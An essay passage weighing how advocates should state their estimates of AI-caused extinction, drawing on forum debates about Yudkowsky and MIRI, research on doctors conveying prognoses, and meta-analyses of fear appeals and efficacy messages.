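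### Critics who reject the risk itself

For some critics, how the warning is delivered doesn't matter. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that "doomers" and "boosters" alike believe that AI's development is inevitable and that AI will be autonomous, powerful and ultimately beneficial if people handle it well. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes this passage for readers frightened by that September's news, along with the book's judgment that the evidence for the doom scenarios is thin or even nonexistent.

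The description suits Amodei better than Yudkowsky, who wants governments to prevent the development that he supposedly thinks inevitable. But Yudkowsky does expect AI to become autonomous and powerful, and Bender and Hanna reject that too. Rewording the warning or making it less certain won't persuade people who reject its premise.

People who reject the forecast may still support some of the same policies. Robbins, writing satirically in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, tells Pinker and Alexander that they both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. A campaigner who wants companies to pay for the harm they cause could work with Pinker and never mention extinction. MIRI would find this harder because it wants a worldwide halt, which is difficult to justify by pointing to smaller harms.

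### Attention and compliance

Defenders of blunt speech can reply that it has worked. When commenters on the 2022 post criticized Yudkowsky's public relations, another answered that without him, far fewer people would be convinced there was a problem. Another thought that many people's dislike of him was mostly irrelevant because the people who liked him had funded his organization and others he inspired. Even Landau-Taylor, who thinks the fears are unfounded, says Yudkowsky was the first to bring predictions of imminent superintelligence to a wider public.

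A third commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was one of the best people they had seen at capturing attention, but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted. They suggested Sam Altman as someone who was a genius at that.

Marcus makes a similar complaint about the whole movement. He calls its members "fabulous at getting publicity" and at raising money, but thinks a decade of doom talk has, on net, made the AI companies richer and more powerful. He says investors put in billions more whenever somebody screams that AI will kill everyone. He offers no evidence that these warnings caused the investment, and the companies also had products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

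There is better evidence that the warnings influenced the people who started those companies. Palladium says they "ironically inspired" Altman, Musk and Amodei to create their laboratories. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, another essay by Landau-Taylor, traces their funding. Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute that became MIRI, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Some of these laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, but people who took the danger seriously helped them at the start.

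Alexander mentions Amodei's early concern to prove that Amodei is sincere. It does, but it also shows that someone can believe the warning and, without giving up or dismissing it, do nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. A person who thinks that somebody will build superintelligence regardless may decide to build it first and more carefully. Yudkowsky's own fatalism about rival companies supports that reasoning, since it implies that the more careful companies would achieve very little by stopping.

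Governments could draw the same conclusion. Landau-Taylor predicts that if campaigners convince the United States government that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will develop AI for the military rather than halt its development. One reader replied that a worried government would do more for alignment than for AI's capabilities. The reader argued that the safety budget has far more room to grow, because the world spends about $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on making AI more powerful. That reply assumes officials would worry about losing control of AI, not just about losing a race to build it. A speaker who tells them only that AI is powerful enough to end the world gives them reason to fear both.

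## The argument that honesty requires stating the odds

A near-certain forecast of extinction can discourage some people, push a few toward desperate acts and make many others stop listening. People who think speakers should give it anyway mostly appeal to honesty. Their case rests on three premises:

1. A speaker who thinks doom is nearly certain misleads people by sounding hopeful.
2. People who mislead others for strategic reasons damage their own judgment and lose other people's trust.
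3. People can respond well to a danger only if somebody has told them about it.

They conclude that speakers should state the odds plainly, whatever this does to morale.

Yudkowsky makes all three claims in the 2022 post. His imagined reader asks whether to pretend that everything is fine, and Yudkowsky answers that he may as well speak plainly if everyone is going to die anyway. He argues that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they couldn't coordinate even with one another. If an unexpected chance of survival appeared, people who had spent years reassuring the public would have to reverse themselves, and the public would have no reason to believe them. He also doubts that people who deceive others for their own good stay honest with themselves.

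For the third premise, he says that if humanity does survive, it will be partly because people talked about the danger. But he admits that he had long tried to avoid panicking people. He stopped because it hadn't worked and there were "no plans left" for panic to disrupt. His case for candor therefore depends partly on his pessimism, since someone who thinks a treaty is within reach still has a plan that panic could disrupt.

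Several readers defended the post for its candor, including some who rejected its forecast. One put the chance of success at about 30% but upvoted the post because they thought people need to share their beliefs to converge on the truth.

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called honest communication a good default. In its communications strategy that May, it reported that well-meaning people had advised it to be more diplomatic and not to waste its credibility on sounding strange. MIRI gave three reasons for refusing. First, many other organizations already offer a softened message, although many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, so there is room for a blunter one. Second, audiences are numb to political performance and notice when somebody is manipulating them. Third, MIRI's demands are so large that only the full message could motivate anyone to meet them. MIRI accepted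 that some people might take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term.

These reasons are mostly predictions about what will work. The first would no longer hold if a dozen other groups became as blunt as MIRI, and the third would no longer hold if experiments showed that the full message made people less willing to act. A duty not to deceive would still apply in both cases, so it matters what that duty covers.

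### What counts as misleading

Leahy and Gabe, who want to halt the development of advanced AI, define lying very broadly. They consider it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, even if every sentence spoken is true. They were writing about people who privately want a halt but publicly support milder rules.

One commenter replied that this covers too much. The commenter takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't usually mention it. People predictably assume otherwise, but nobody would call the silence deceit. The comment refers to Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker will tell them what is relevant. If a mother of four says "I have two children," her sentence is true, but people will reasonably conclude that she has only two. The iron supplement is different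 because listeners don't rely on people to mention it.

Leaving out extinction is more like leaving out two of the children. Another commenter described advocates in Washington who call for regulation because AI could help people make biological weapons. The advocates believe this, but the commenter guessed that many of them worry more about AI taking over and don't say so because they would lose credibility. The commenter found this troubling but didn't call it a lie, since people in politics leave many of their beliefs unsaid. But they would be lying if an official asked them directly about a takeover and they made the risk sound lower than they thought it was.

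People can disagree about whether honesty requires stating the odds even when someone asks for them directly. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, how much risk human-like AI posed. Matheny said he didn't know and listed measures that would help whether the risk was high or low. One reader thought this failed to convey what Matheny believed, while another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. The answer is hard to call false because nobody can calculate the risk. But "I don't know" is compatible with both 1% and 90%, and a senator deciding how to vote would want to know which is closer.

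In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people to say what they really believe about AI, loudly and often. Replying to comments on the post, he suggests that speakers ask themselves whether they have plainly named the main problem and how dire they think it is. They don't have to cause as much concern as they can. Someone who thinks the danger is large would pass this test by saying "this is your most likely cause of death", but not by saying that extinction deserves attention even if the chance is very small. The second statement may well be true, but a listener would conclude that the speaker isn't very worried.

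### One forecast in six wordings

Soares's test still leaves speakers a lot of choice. Suppose a speaker thinks governments have a 4% chance of stopping the development of superintelligence. If they succeed, everyone survives, and if they fail, there is a 99% chance that everyone dies. The speaker's p(doom) is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 95%. Here are six ways to put it:

| Wording | Is it honest? |
|---|---|
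| "There's a 95% chance that AI will kill us all." | Yes, but listeners don't learn what could change the number |
| "If companies keep building this, it will almost certainly kill us all. Governments could stop them." | Yes, but listeners may think governments are likely to act |
| "I expect governments to fail. If they succeed, we live, so please help me push them." | Yes, and listeners learn both how bad things look and what would help |
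| "Each percentage point we add to the chance of a halt saves about 80 million lives on average." | Yes, but listeners don't learn how low the chance is |
| "We have a good chance if we act now." | No, because the speaker thinks the chance is about 5% |
| "It's hopeless." | No, for the same reason |

The first four wordings would probably affect listeners very differently, so a speaker can't defend the first by saying that honesty required it. "It's hopeless" is as inaccurate as "we have a good chance", so anyone who thinks there is a real chance of survival can't honestly use the most fatalistic version of the message.

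The second and fourth wordings are honest only if the speaker isn't counting on listeners to misunderstand. One way to check is to imagine a listener asking, "So how likely are we to survive?" A speaker who would readily answer "about 5%" was choosing what to emphasize, but one who would dodge the question was hiding the estimate.

Yudkowsky also treats tone as a strategic choice. In his 2022 post, he tells readers not to run through the streets wailing of doom, because others would then associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions.

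Yudkowsky offers readers who might panic "an easy line of retreat" from his forecast. At the end of the post, he reminds them that many serious people think advanced AI is 30 years away. He expects readers who find this very persuasive to be happier, more productive and less disruptive if they keep believing it. This doesn't fit well with his case for plain speech, since he is encouraging some people to keep a belief he thinks is false because of how they would behave without it.

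### How sure, and on what condition

A bare "95%" leaves out how the speaker arrived at the number and how many experts disagree. One commenter, who welcomed the bluntness of MIRI's communications strategy, put their own p(doom) below 20% and said MIRI's much higher estimates seemed to rest on informal arguments that produced no predictions anyone could check before the predicted catastrophe. Another replied that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without being able to forecast the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that those scientists also forecast the climate in 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before impact.

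The third commenter has the better argument. A speaker with no such intermediate predictions may be sincere, but should tell the audience that the estimate rests on reasoning and not on a record of successful forecasts.

Speakers also have to be careful about whose support they claim. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and the field's most cited researchers don't. This is a fair reply to someone who says there is no serious danger. But Hinton's and Amodei's estimates are far lower than Yudkowsky's, so a speaker who cites them in support of 95% is claiming agreement that doesn't exist. A speaker could also briefly mention that one of Yudkowsky's own colleagues, commenting on the 2022 post, said most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky did.

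Too much hedging can mislead people as well. Soares thinks some people get so absorbed in arguing about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they forget they are quite sure the whole situation is reckless, and they give elected officials a vague answer. Buck Shlegeris doubted that this happened much and warned about the opposite mistake, treating a contested claim as obvious. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they may not feel free to ask for the reasons. He recommended stating concerns plainly while acknowledging that they may not be obvious to the listener. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to find something obvious.

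A forecast that assumes nobody will intervene has to include that assumption, or it gives a probability that the speaker doesn't hold. One commenter on the essay by Leahy and Gabe showed how to do this by giving four separate estimates of p(doom):

- 35% overall
- 25% if an executive order paused the scaling up of AI models in 2024
- 5% if a good regulatory agency became law in 2024
- 3% if countries cooperated on pausing all AI-related progress, including hardware, for at least ten years

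The commenter warned that the numbers were rough and reflected more than the effect of each policy. For example, countries that managed to agree on such a strict pause would probably be handling AI well in other ways too, which accounts for some of the drop from 35% to 3%. Even so, a listener learns from the numbers that the commenter has much more faith in a good regulator than in an executive order, which "35%" alone would not have shown.

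Soares asks the same of optimists. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely only because they expect humanity to change course should still say that humanity is now heading for disaster. Conversely, a pessimist, like the speaker with the six wordings, can accurately warn about what will happen "if companies keep building," but if they also think there is a 96% chance that companies will, they should say that too.

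### If the truth discourages people

A speaker could follow all this advice and still leave people too discouraged to act. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can therefore object that a true message might lead to more deaths than a comforting one. If humanity's survival is at stake, keeping a clean conscience seems a poor reason for a speaker to make survival less likely.

The objection is especially serious for political forecasts, because they can help bring about what they predict. Suppose governments have a 4% chance of acting if the public thinks the cause is lost and a 30% chance if the public thinks it can win. Either figure will be accurate if a speaker convinces everyone of it, so honesty gives the speaker no reason to choose one over the other.

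Few speakers have enough influence to change the chance of a treaty, and nothing the public believes will make superintelligence safer once someone has built it. But a famous speaker shouldn't talk about the chance of a treaty as if their words couldn't affect it.

Leahy and Gabe ask whether people should be honest even when it seems to increase the chance of doom, and they answer yes. They argue partly from consequences. They say that others often told them they held a minority view within AI safety, because so many people who agreed with them kept quiet. When one person hides their support for a halt, the next person who admits to it looks more extreme.

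Candor can also harm other people. A commenter on their essay described inexperienced advocates who arrive in Washington with a good proposal and little idea of how Congress works. Staff members listen politely and laugh about the meeting afterward. When a more established group brings a similar proposal six months later, officials already associate it with people they don't take seriously.

The most common reply to the consequentialist is that listeners eventually notice a softened message and stop trusting the speaker. Soares cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks the bill seemed "fishy" because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. A friend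 who had helped draft it concluded instead that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both theories.

Soares has some evidence that blunt talk is well received. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years, was a bigger worry. When Soares and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book from about seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement.

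This is encouraging for them, but it doesn't show that blunt messages work better than softer ones. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment on the book, and the members of Congress who praised it privately wouldn't do so in public. The friend who worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but noted that a strategy that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023. The book also described what could prevent the disaster, so its reception is weak evidence about messages that offer no way to prevent it.

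The argument about trust applies more strongly to some speakers than to others. Anyone can look up what Yudkowsky has written since 2022, so a cheerful speech from him would immediately look dishonest. An unknown campaigner who sounds more hopeful than they feel may never be found out. The consequentialist could still tell that campaigner to lie, unless honesty matters for its own sake or the habit of lying would harm the campaigner's judgment.

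### What doctors have learned about bad news

One of the Bankless hosts compared Yudkowsky to a doctor. Doctors also have to choose between candor and comfort when the odds are poor, and they have much better evidence about the results.

*Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* (Etkind, Weetman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 205 studies and other documents and found that patients usually wanted doctors to be open with them. When doctors avoided the subject without being asked to, patients tended to feel frustrated and unprepared, and to trust their doctors less. The review found little evidence that talking about uncertainty reduced hope in patients who wanted the conversation, but the evidence on distress was mixed. Because much of this evidence comes from interviews and earlier reviews, it is more reliable on what patients value than on the effects of candor.

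van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, looked only at quantitative studies and found 18. Patients whose doctors discussed the prognosis understood it better, and their relationship with the doctor was no worse and sometimes better. The emotional effects were less clear. In a study of 86 men with advanced cancer, those with a bleaker view of their prognosis were more depressed if they reported little or no discussion of it, but not if they reported a full one. When the researchers used the oncologists' accounts of the discussions, however, a bleaker view went with more anxiety only after full discussions.

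One experiment in that review comes close to testing how bad news is delivered separately from what is said. Sixty healthy women watched a video of a doctor explaining that a cancer was incurable. Some saw a version in which the doctor added reassuring comments without concealing the bad news. These women rated the doctor as more empathetic and supportive, and they remembered about as much as the others did.

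Work on glioblastoma has found similar results. Patients with this incurable brain cancer typically survive for 15 to 20 months with standard treatment. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (Fortunato, Scharf and colleagues, 2026) describes patients and caregivers who felt that a conversation about prognosis had taken away their hope. Doctors had told them "there is no hope", which is a judgment about the prognosis rather than part of it. By contrast, 672 patients with advanced cancer were more hopeful three months after a discussion about the end of life. People who know they can't be cured may still hope for a good year or a peaceful death.

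Fortunato and colleagues also recommend spreading the news over more than one visit. Doctors should say at the first visit that the cancer is incurable and will probably affect the patient's thinking, since patients need to know this to make decisions while they still can. An estimate of life expectancy can usually wait, because shocked patients forget much of what they hear and some test results take weeks. A speaker on AI could similarly explain what would cause a catastrophe and what would prevent it before giving a p(doom). But a podcast listener may never hear the speaker again, so the speaker can't leave anything essential until later.

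Doctors can also find out how much a patient wants to know, since some would rather not hear a prognosis. Etkind and colleagues describe an approach in which the doctor asks, tells and then checks what the patient has understood. Someone speaking to millions can't ask each listener, and the warning at the start of the Bankless episode was about as close as a broadcaster can get. Doctors can then describe several possible outcomes, explain why they are unsure and promise to keep caring for the patient whatever happens. A speaker on AI can do the first two but can't make quite the same promise. The nearest equivalent may be to give people something useful to do and keep working on it with them.

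The comparison with medical prognosis has other limits. An oncologist's estimate is based on data from thousands of earlier patients, and a second oncologist would probably give a similar one. No such data exist for human extinction, and a second AI expert might well give a very different estimate, such as 5%. Speakers on AI therefore have more reason than doctors to explain how uncertain they are.

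Doctors can also misuse bad news. In a study of recorded consultations that Fortunato and colleagues cite, doctors most often raised the possibility of death when patients were resisting a recommended treatment. The warnings may have been true, but the doctors were using them to win an argument. Speakers who mention extinction mainly when someone questions their preferred policy invite the suspicion that they are doing the same.

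Patients and caregivers generally want doctors to deliver a prognosis in a way that maintains hope, according to *What outcomes do studies use to measure the impact of prognostication*, a systematic review. That hope can help a dying patient without changing the outcome, and a doctor has served a patient well if the patient hears the truth and makes peace with it. But a voter who makes peace with the claim that AI will kill everyone has become resigned.

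## What research on fear appeals says about threat without hope

Measuring the average effect of a bleak forecast takes an experiment, because patients, podcast hosts and forum users can only describe how it affected them. Psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals since the 1950s. They usually give some people a frightening message about a danger such as smoking or tetanus, give others a milder message or none, and compare what the two groups then think, intend or do. Researchers have hardly ever told people that nothing will help, but the messages they have tested vary a good deal in how much hope they offer.

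### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

Kim Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why such messages sometimes fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, later adapted it for people who write public warnings. According to the model, a listener goes through up to three steps:

1. The listener judges the threat, asking how severe the danger is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
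2. If the threat seems serious, the listener becomes afraid and judges efficacy, asking whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it.
3. If efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, the listener deals with the danger by changing their attitudes, intentions or behavior. If the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, they deal with their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, play down the danger or resent the message as manipulative.

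Someone who is worried about skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably wear it. Someone just as worried who thinks it is already too late will try not to think about skin cancer. The threat determines how strongly people react, but whether they protect themselves or avoid the subject depends on efficacy, their belief that they can do something about the threat.

Witte defines the critical point as the point where threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People with moderate confidence in an action become more willing to take it as the threat grows, until the threat suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. People with high confidence never reach this point, while people with very little confidence reach it immediately.

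Witte also turned the comparison into a formula:

score = standardized efficacy − standardized threat

People with positive scores are expected to deal with the danger, and people with negative scores to deal with their fear. Witte tested this prediction on two groups of students, 40 in one and 146 in the other, who had read a message about AIDS. In the smaller group, students with positive scores had more favorable attitudes toward condoms, while those with negative scores tended to avoid thinking about AIDS and to feel manipulated. Intentions to use condoms did not differ significantly between students with positive and negative scores.

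Witte described these results as preliminary. The formula also uses standardized scores, which compare each person with the group's average, so about half of any audience will come out negative, however hopeful the audience is overall. The formula can therefore identify the more discouraged listeners, but it can't show whether a message has discouraged everyone.

A speaker who says "AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and nobody can stop it" is describing the most severe threat possible, calling it nearly certain and denying that any action would work. The model predicts that listeners who believe all of this will pass the critical point at once and deal only with their fear, and that this reaction will be stronger the more convincing the threat is. A speaker who says that governments could stop AI with a treaty can describe the same threat without this result, provided that listeners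 believe the treaty could work.

Avoiding the subject resembles resignation, while playing down the danger and resenting the message are forms of dismissal. The model therefore suggests that people may dismiss the forecast for two reasons. Some people find it preposterous, so they stop at the first step and never become afraid. Others may call it preposterous because it frightens them and they can't do anything about it. Only the second group is likely to change their minds if they hear about a treaty.

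Witte thinks that offering reassurance to avoid frightening people can also go wrong. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, but 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

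### What 248 samples show

In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested the model's claims about efficacy, along with several rival theories. Their meta-analysis combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a less frightening one, a neutral one or no message, and measured attitudes, intentions or behavior.

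Because studies use different scales, the team converted every result to a measure called d:

d = (average after the more frightening message − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. A positive d means the more frightening message moved people toward what it recommended, and a negative d means it moved them away from it.

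The overall average was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If people rated their willingness to call a senator from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a gain of about six points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group would be more willing than about 61% of the comparison group. This effect is modest considering that the messages raised fear by d = 1.00 in the 71 samples that measured it directly.

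Fear appeals that included an efficacy statement, which tells people what would help, had an average effect size of d = 0.43 (92 samples), compared with d = 0.21 for those without one (154 samples). Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that fear appeals backfire without an efficacy statement, from a weak one, that they merely work less well. Their results support the weak hypothesis, because messages without the statement still moved people slightly in the recommended direction.

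Giving a high estimate of the danger did not seem to weaken a message either. Messages that emphasized both how severe a danger was and how likely it was to affect the audience had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for those that emphasized only severity. A speaker with a high p(doom) emphasizes both, so this gives some support to stating the odds bluntly, although none of the studies concerned a danger that would kill everyone.

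The team found no type of message, recommended behavior or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired, but this finding is about averages. Results varied far more from sample to sample than chance would explain, and dozens of samples had a negative d. The team also didn't count avoidance or denial as outcomes, so a message that made people avoid a subject without changing their intentions would appear to have no effect.

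Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high fear with moderate fear in 21 samples where researchers had used at least three levels of fear. The average difference was close to zero (d = −0.05), so a speaker who has already made an audience moderately afraid may gain nothing by frightening them further. But the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, which means the extra fear could have done moderate harm or good.

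Witte's critical point suggests that extra fear should do the most harm when efficacy is low. Only one study in this comparison, by Chu in 1966, divided its samples by efficacy, and it found the opposite. High fear outperformed moderate fear by 1.06 when efficacy was low and by 0.36 when it was high, but did slightly worse at medium efficacy. One old study can't refute the model, but the best available test of the critical point doesn't support it.

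### Reminders of death

A warning about extinction is also a reminder of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people anxious, and they cope by boosting their self-esteem. A message that mentions death should therefore work better if it recommends something that makes people feel good about themselves, such as dieting, and worse if it discourages something that does, such as tanning. If this is right, an engineer who hears that the work they are proudest of will kill everyone might become more attached to it.

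Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the theory's predictions had failed. Among messages that asked people to give up a source of self-esteem, those that mentioned death had an average effect of −0.11 (18 samples), and those that didn't had an average effect of 0.48 (six samples). The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the confidence intervals overlapped, which the team treated as showing no difference. Another prediction, that messages mentioning death would work better after a delay, failed in the same way. The −0.11 was the only negative average for any category the team tested, and its interval included zero.

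Tannenbaum's (2015) dissertation, also called *Appealing to Fear*, used the same 248 samples and reported that the predictions had succeeded, which makes the failure look less decisive. The dissertation's fixed-effects analysis assumed that every study measures the same underlying effect, which tends to produce narrower confidence intervals. The article allowed the effect to vary between studies, which is more realistic for such varied experiments. The theory may still be right about some messages, but these studies are too few and too inconsistent to show it.

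### Why the reviews disagree

Other reviews put more emphasis on efficacy. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when paired with high-efficacy messages and produced the most defensive responses, such as avoidance, when paired with low-efficacy ones. Tannenbaum's larger review did not count defensive responses, so it would miss this harmful effect.

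*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that measured behavior and tested every combination of high or low threat with high or low efficacy. This design shows whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Only six studies qualified. Raising the threat changed behavior when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no significant effect when efficacy was low. Raising efficacy changed behavior when the threat was high (d = 0.71) but not when it was low.

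In a 2016 article for campaign designers on the website Sciencer, Peters argued that earlier reviews' criteria for including studies were too loose. An experiment that never raises people's confidence that they can remove a threat can't show whether fear works once they have that confidence.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, looking only at intentions and behavior. Albarracín had also worked on the 2015 review. Fear appeals had an overall effect of d = 0.31. The effect averaged 0.35 for messages saying that the recommended action works and 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no clear difference.

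| Review | Evidence | Outcomes | Effect of more fear with efficacy | Effect of more fear without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behavior | 0.31 | Not significant |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples | Attitudes, intentions and behavior | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons | Intentions and behavior | 0.35 (response efficacy) | 0.18 (response efficacy) |

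The reviews differ partly because they measured different things. Attitudes are easier to change than behavior, so a review that combines the two will tend to find larger effects than one that counts only behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study it covered checked whether people got vaccinated, and that study found no difference.

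Tannenbaum's team had a large body of evidence, but they mostly compared studies that used efficacy statements with studies that didn't. Those studies may have differed in other ways, such as their topic or the skill of the people who wrote the messages. Peters and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing groups within the same experiment, but they had only six studies, too few to rule out a small effect of threat when efficacy is low.

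A speaker who has already decided to give a frightening forecast can set much of this disagreement aside. The figures in the table measure the benefit of making a message more frightening, but this speaker needs to know the benefit of adding hope to a message that is already frightening, which Peters and colleagues' 0.71 estimates. Bigsby and Albarracín calculated a similar figure from 19 comparisons with 2,166 people. Readers of a frightening message who also read positive efficacy information scored 0.79 higher on intentions and behavior than those who read negative information or none. This is more than twice the average benefit of making a message more frightening.

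Peters and colleagues recommend using threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. According to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín similarly advised against relying on fear alone and thought that training people in the skills they need would usually work better.

More recent work has not settled what happens when efficacy is low. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies with a total of 10,658 people, but they examined language that threatens people's freedom to choose, not fear or efficacy. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* tested both threat and efficacy in an experiment. People who read the more threatening article did not have stronger intentions to follow the rules. But the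 article raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, probably because everyone had already heard a lot about COVID. The efficacy text made people slightly more confident in themselves but no more confident that the measures worked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much threat or efficacy matters.

### Leaving out hope and denying it

None of the averages for messages "without efficacy" describes a fatalistic message. A leaflet warning that smoking causes cancer has no efficacy statement if it doesn't mention whether quitting helps, but nearly all smokers already believe that it does. In Witte's model, people fall back on such beliefs when a message leaves efficacy out. A speaker who says "nobody can stop it", by contrast, tries to remove the audience's belief that action can help.

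Two studies in Tannenbaum's review show that fear can work well when a message leaves efficacy out. In an experiment on tetanus vaccination by Ordoñana and colleagues, fear had about the same effect without an efficacy message (0.59) as with one (0.52). In a study of exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, fear had an effect of 1.42 without an efficacy message, larger than in any group that received one. These samples had only 40 to 47 people each, but the results make sense if people already knew that vaccines prevent tetanus and that exercise is good for them.

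People have much less experience to draw on with AI. Someone hearing for the first time that AI could cause extinction may have no idea whether a treaty could work or whether politicians read letters from constituents. A warning that leaves out what would help could discourage them almost as much as being told that nothing would.

The closest evidence on denied hope comes from experiments that told some people that an action was effective or easy and told others that it was less effective or difficult. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the results separately for each group. In these examples, d again shows the effect of a more frightening message compared with a less frightening one:

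| Study | Effect of more fear when efficacy was low | Effect of more fear when efficacy was high |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Cappella, 2009 | −0.01 (277 people) | 0.81 (278 people) |
| Chu, 1966 | 0.36 (240 people) | 1.71 (231 people) |
| Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues, 2004 | −0.19 (55 people) | 0.10 (55 people) |
| Self and Rogers, 1990 | −0.55 (42 people) | 0.64 (42 people) |
| Smerecnik and Ruiter, 2010 | −0.19 (30 people) | 0.76 (30 people) |
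| Smalec and Klingle, 2000 | −0.60 (22 people) | 1.40 (22 people) |
| Kleinot and Rogers, 1982 | 0.77 (22 people) | 1.16 (22 people) |

In all seven studies, fear was more effective when efficacy was high. In five of them, it had no effect or a negative one when efficacy was low. But the large negative effects come from small samples. With 22 people, the 95% interval around −0.60 runs from roughly −1.45 to 0.25, so chance could explain the result. Wong and Cappella had more than ten times as many people and found almost no effect among those with low efficacy. This suggests that fear does little when an action looks ineffective, but it is not good evidence that fear backfires.

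The low-efficacy messages were also far milder than fatalism, which tells people that they will die whatever they do. Bigsby and Albarracín quote some of these messages. Smerecnik and Ruiter told people that they could become infected with HIV even while using a condom, which is true but does not mean that condoms are useless. Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues described breast self-examination as difficult and less effective at finding cancer. Smalec and Klingle warned that it would probably be hard to admit a problem to a stranger.

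Bigsby and Albarracín separated messages that gave negative information about an action's efficacy from messages that gave none. Earlier reviews had combined the two, so Tannenbaum's average of 0.21 includes some of both. The effect of fear was 0.23 when the message said the action was ineffective (17 comparisons, 1,311 people) and 0.18 when it said nothing about effectiveness, although they had expected people to respond worse to the negative information. The effect was lower, at 0.09, when the message said the action was hard to take (ten comparisons, 575 people). Neither kind of negative information produced an effect significantly different from saying nothing.

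This is some evidence against the idea that discouraging messages backfire, and it covers more studies than the selected pairs above. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that any mention of efficacy, even a negative one, may make people think about what they could do. But they advise against drawing conclusions from so few studies. They think such messages are rarely tested because researchers consider it unethical to try to convince people that they can't protect themselves.

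Even a large number of these studies wouldn't show how discouraging information affects people. When researchers measure the effect of fear at low efficacy, both groups usually read the discouraging text and only the level of fear differs, so the result shows whether fear helps people who have already heard that an action works badly. To measure the effect of the discouraging information itself, researchers would have to give three groups the same frightening forecast, tell one group that an action would work, tell another that nothing would work, and give the third no information about efficacy. The comparison behind the 0.79 figure is close to this, but it sets positive information against a mixture of negative information and no information.

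Strictly speaking, a fully fatalistic message isn't a fear appeal, because a speaker who says that nothing will help gives the audience no advice to follow. To calculate an effect size (d), researchers would first have to choose an action, such as calling a senator, and measure how willing people were to take it.

### From health choices to politics

People who quit smoking get most of the benefit themselves, even if nobody else quits, whereas a person who calls a senator about AI shares any benefit with eight billion others. The reviews coded messages for self-efficacy (whether people can take the action) and response efficacy (whether the action works), but not for collective efficacy (whether people can succeed by acting together). Campaigners therefore can't assume that telling people an action is effective and doable will have the same effect when it works only if 100,000 people take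 part.

The results for topics closer to politics are weaker. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, fear appeals about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06 (11 comparisons), compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum's team found a higher average of 0.24 for messages about the environment or society, close to its average for all topics. These messages may have asked people to change what they buy, for example, rather than to take political action.

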